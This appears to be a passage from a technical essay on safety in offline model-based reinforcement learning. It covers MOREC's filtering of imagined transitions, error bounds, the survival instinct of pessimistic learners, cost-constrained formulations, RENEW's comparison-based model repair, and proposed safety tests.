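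The safe-horizon result in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows how much a more accurate model helps. The result depends on δ, the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and MOREC's effective horizon of 100 steps, it limits the size of a reversal between the model's ranking of two policies and the real one to about 10,000 × δ. If δ is 1 per cent, the limit is 100, which guarantees nothing because returns cannot exceed 100. At 0.1 per cent, the limit is 10. Accuracy does limit exploitation, but a filter that lowers only the average error does not improve the guarantee, because δ measures the worst case.

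MOREC does not train its policy to maximise the dynamics reward. The policy can benefit from a false transition only if the ensemble generates it, the discriminators accept it and the uncertainty penalty is small. Averaging many discriminators also makes it less likely that a single faulty one determines whether a transition is accepted.

These layers help less if they miss the same false transitions. If the filter and the penalty each miss 10 per cent independently, 1 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10 per cent do. Shared failures are plausible because all the networks are trained on the same logged data, and on some HalfCheetah data the averaged score was higher for false transitions than for true ones.

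### Rare failures behind a good average

A policy with a high average return may still occasionally fail badly. On Hopper's medium data, MOREC-MOPO's normalised score was 107.0 ± 0.3 over five training runs. A policy that scored 108 in 99 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest would also average about 107. If every training run produced such a policy, their averages could still be close together.

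MOREC's cut-off and penalties target extreme cases, and Luo and colleagues measured the largest prediction errors in the rollouts as well as typical ones. These measurements are useful evidence about the model's worst mistakes, but finding out how often the robot falls requires counting the falls.

### Safety from staying near the data

Pessimism can produce safe behaviour even when the task reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents in experiments that included three kinds of wrong reward: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. ATAC, a pessimistic model-free algorithm, still outperformed the recorded behaviour on several Hopper data sets and kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged staying upright.

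Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. A sufficiently pessimistic learner treats unrecorded states and actions as bad, so it favours policies that stay within the data over the long term. In effect it solves the problem

maximise the given reward, subject to staying among recorded state–action pairs.

Copying recorded actions does not achieve the same result as pessimistic learning. In Li and colleagues' small grid-world example, the agent must reach a key and avoid lava, and recordings stop early when the agent touches the lava. A cloned policy fails because it copies the bad recordings too. A pessimistic learner reaches the key even with wrong rewards, because it chooses actions that keep it within the data for longer.

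How well agents trained with wrong rewards perform depends on the data. Many Hopper recordings end when the robot falls, so longer recordings show better behaviour. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better there than the recorded behaviour or a cloned policy. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, they also generally did worse than agents with the true reward, because an agent can stay close to varied data in many ways, including bad ones.

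Li and colleagues prove that idealised versions of MOPO and MOReL produce policies that tend to stay close to the data. MOREC-MOPO keeps MOPO's penalty, so it probably retains some of this tendency. But the dynamics reward is meant to make rollouts usable further from the data, and a policy that takes advantage of this gives up some of the safety of staying close. Its safety then depends on the dynamics reward being right where there is no data to check it.

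This tension matters for one simple way of making offline learning safer, which is to delete unsafe transitions from the data before training. Li and colleagues tested this on SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which unsafe events carry a cost. They removed every transition with a cost above zero and trained two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. Performance was comparable to that of the best specialised method on each task, even though the specialised methods used all the data and knew the cost limit. Costs were generally low except on the "circle" tasks, where other methods also struggled. Li and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

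Deleting dangerous transitions from the data works for a pessimistic method because such a method avoids whatever the data lacks. It could make a method that generalises less safe. If someone deleted every step onto lava from the grid world's log, a dynamics model might predict that the agent can cross lava squares like any others. A discriminator that had learned only that each move shifts the agent by one square could then accept the prediction. For MOREC, it would be better to keep the dangerous transitions and label their costs.

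### Explicit limits on cost

With labelled costs, a designer can state the limit directly. The standard formulation is a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit.

In the refrigerator example, each step with a power above 1.2 could have a cost of 1. A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract λ × cost from the task reward and adjust λ until the policy complies. With the door open, the policy could hold −1 °C at a power of 1.28 and lose λ points per step, or it could use a power of 1.2, let the temperature settle at 0 °C and lose one point per step for missing the target. In the long run, obeying the limit is better if λ is above 1.

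A model-based method has to estimate future costs from rollouts, so model errors can make a dangerous policy look compliant. Lobel and Parr's bound applies to costs as well as rewards, so small errors at each step can cause the method to miss a large part of the total cost.

Filtering could make these estimates more accurate. Because the dynamics reward does not depend on the task, a designer could change the limit without retraining the discriminators. But the cut-off would need to change, because a policy looks harmless if its rollout stops just before an accident and the remaining cost counts as zero. Assuming the maximum cost after every cut-off would avoid this, but it would also make some safe policies look dangerous.

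A limit on expected cost still permits rare disasters. For example, a limit of 1 allows a policy to incur a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred if the other runs incur none. If such a run is unacceptable, the designer has to limit the probability of a disaster as well as the expected cost.

### Asking people what looks real

Human judgement can supply knowledge that the recorded data lacks. Anyone who has driven a car knows that releasing the brake at 20 m/s does not stop it at once, and this resolves the two-car example, which the data could not. RENEW, a method by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, uses this kind of knowledge to repair the dynamics model itself through comparisons between imagined transitions, without new recordings.

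The question is which of two transitions looks more realistic, not which is better for the task. Someone judging success in a maze might prefer a shortcut through a wall, and training on that preference would reinforce the model's error. The method treats the model's own log-probabilities, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, as scores for the two transitions:

probability of preferring the first = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)).

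If the model gives a move through a wall a log-probability of −3 and a move that stops at the wall −4, the formula implies a 73 per cent preference for the impossible move. If the label favours the move that stops, training makes the impossible move less likely relative to it.

Labels are wasted where the model is already right, so RENEW selects more questions about starting states where the three networks in its ensemble disagree. After each round of training, it measures the disagreement again and chooses new questions. In the maze experiments, each network first learned from 500 recorded transitions, and RENEW then used 1,600 labels. The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly, averaged over ten training runs.

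| Maze size | Before labels | Questions from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

The choice of questions can also keep labels from making the model less accurate. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels on random states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026.

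In these experiments, a program rather than a person compared the predictions. It knew the true next state and chose whichever prediction was closer. People would make mistakes, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues intend the method for obvious violations of physics, not subtle ones. A model learned entirely from comparisons also needed about a million labels to reach errors comparable to those of a model learned from 1,000 recorded transitions.

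RENEW's advantage was less consistent on two small control tasks with continuous states. With two candidates per question, random questions gave a lower error than RENEW on both tasks (15.1 against 18.6 on Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum). Predictions drawn from the same Gaussian tend to be similar, so comparing them reveals little. The walking robot tasks have the same problem in more dimensions.

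Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and uncertainty, but not the returns or accidents of policies trained in the repaired models. Choosing questions by how much the networks disagree also leads to fewer questions about mistakes they all share. Similar comparisons could help correct a dynamics reward outside the data, but neither Bhamidipaty's group nor Luo's tested this.

### Measuring safety directly

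A convincing safety test of MOREC would define disasters in advance and count them separately from the return. For a walking robot, these might include falls and joint forces above a safe limit. If a policy completes 50 independent runs without a disaster, its true disaster rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand, at the same confidence level, takes about 3,000 runs without a disaster.

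The training procedure needs repeated tests too. Even if five training runs all produce safe policies, the procedure could still produce unsafe ones up to 45 per cent of the time, at the same confidence level.

The researchers should also vary how often a hazard appears in the log. They could prepare three versions, in which the hazard is common, rare or absent, then deploy the resulting policies where it occurs. The simulator would supply the true next states for each policy's actions, which would show how often the filter accepts badly wrong transitions and how often it rejects real but dangerous ones. The researchers would have to set all thresholds and penalties from the log alone.

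A safety test of MOREC should compare the model's predicted return and cost with those in the real environment throughout training. If the predicted return kept rising while the real one fell, that would suggest the policy was exploiting errors in the model. Repeating the test with only the filter, only the penalty, both, and neither would show which of them prevents accidents. Li and colleagues recommend evaluating offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as the true one, which would also be useful here. If MOREC's policies remained just as safe with a task reward of zero, much of their safety would probably come from pessimism and the choice of data.
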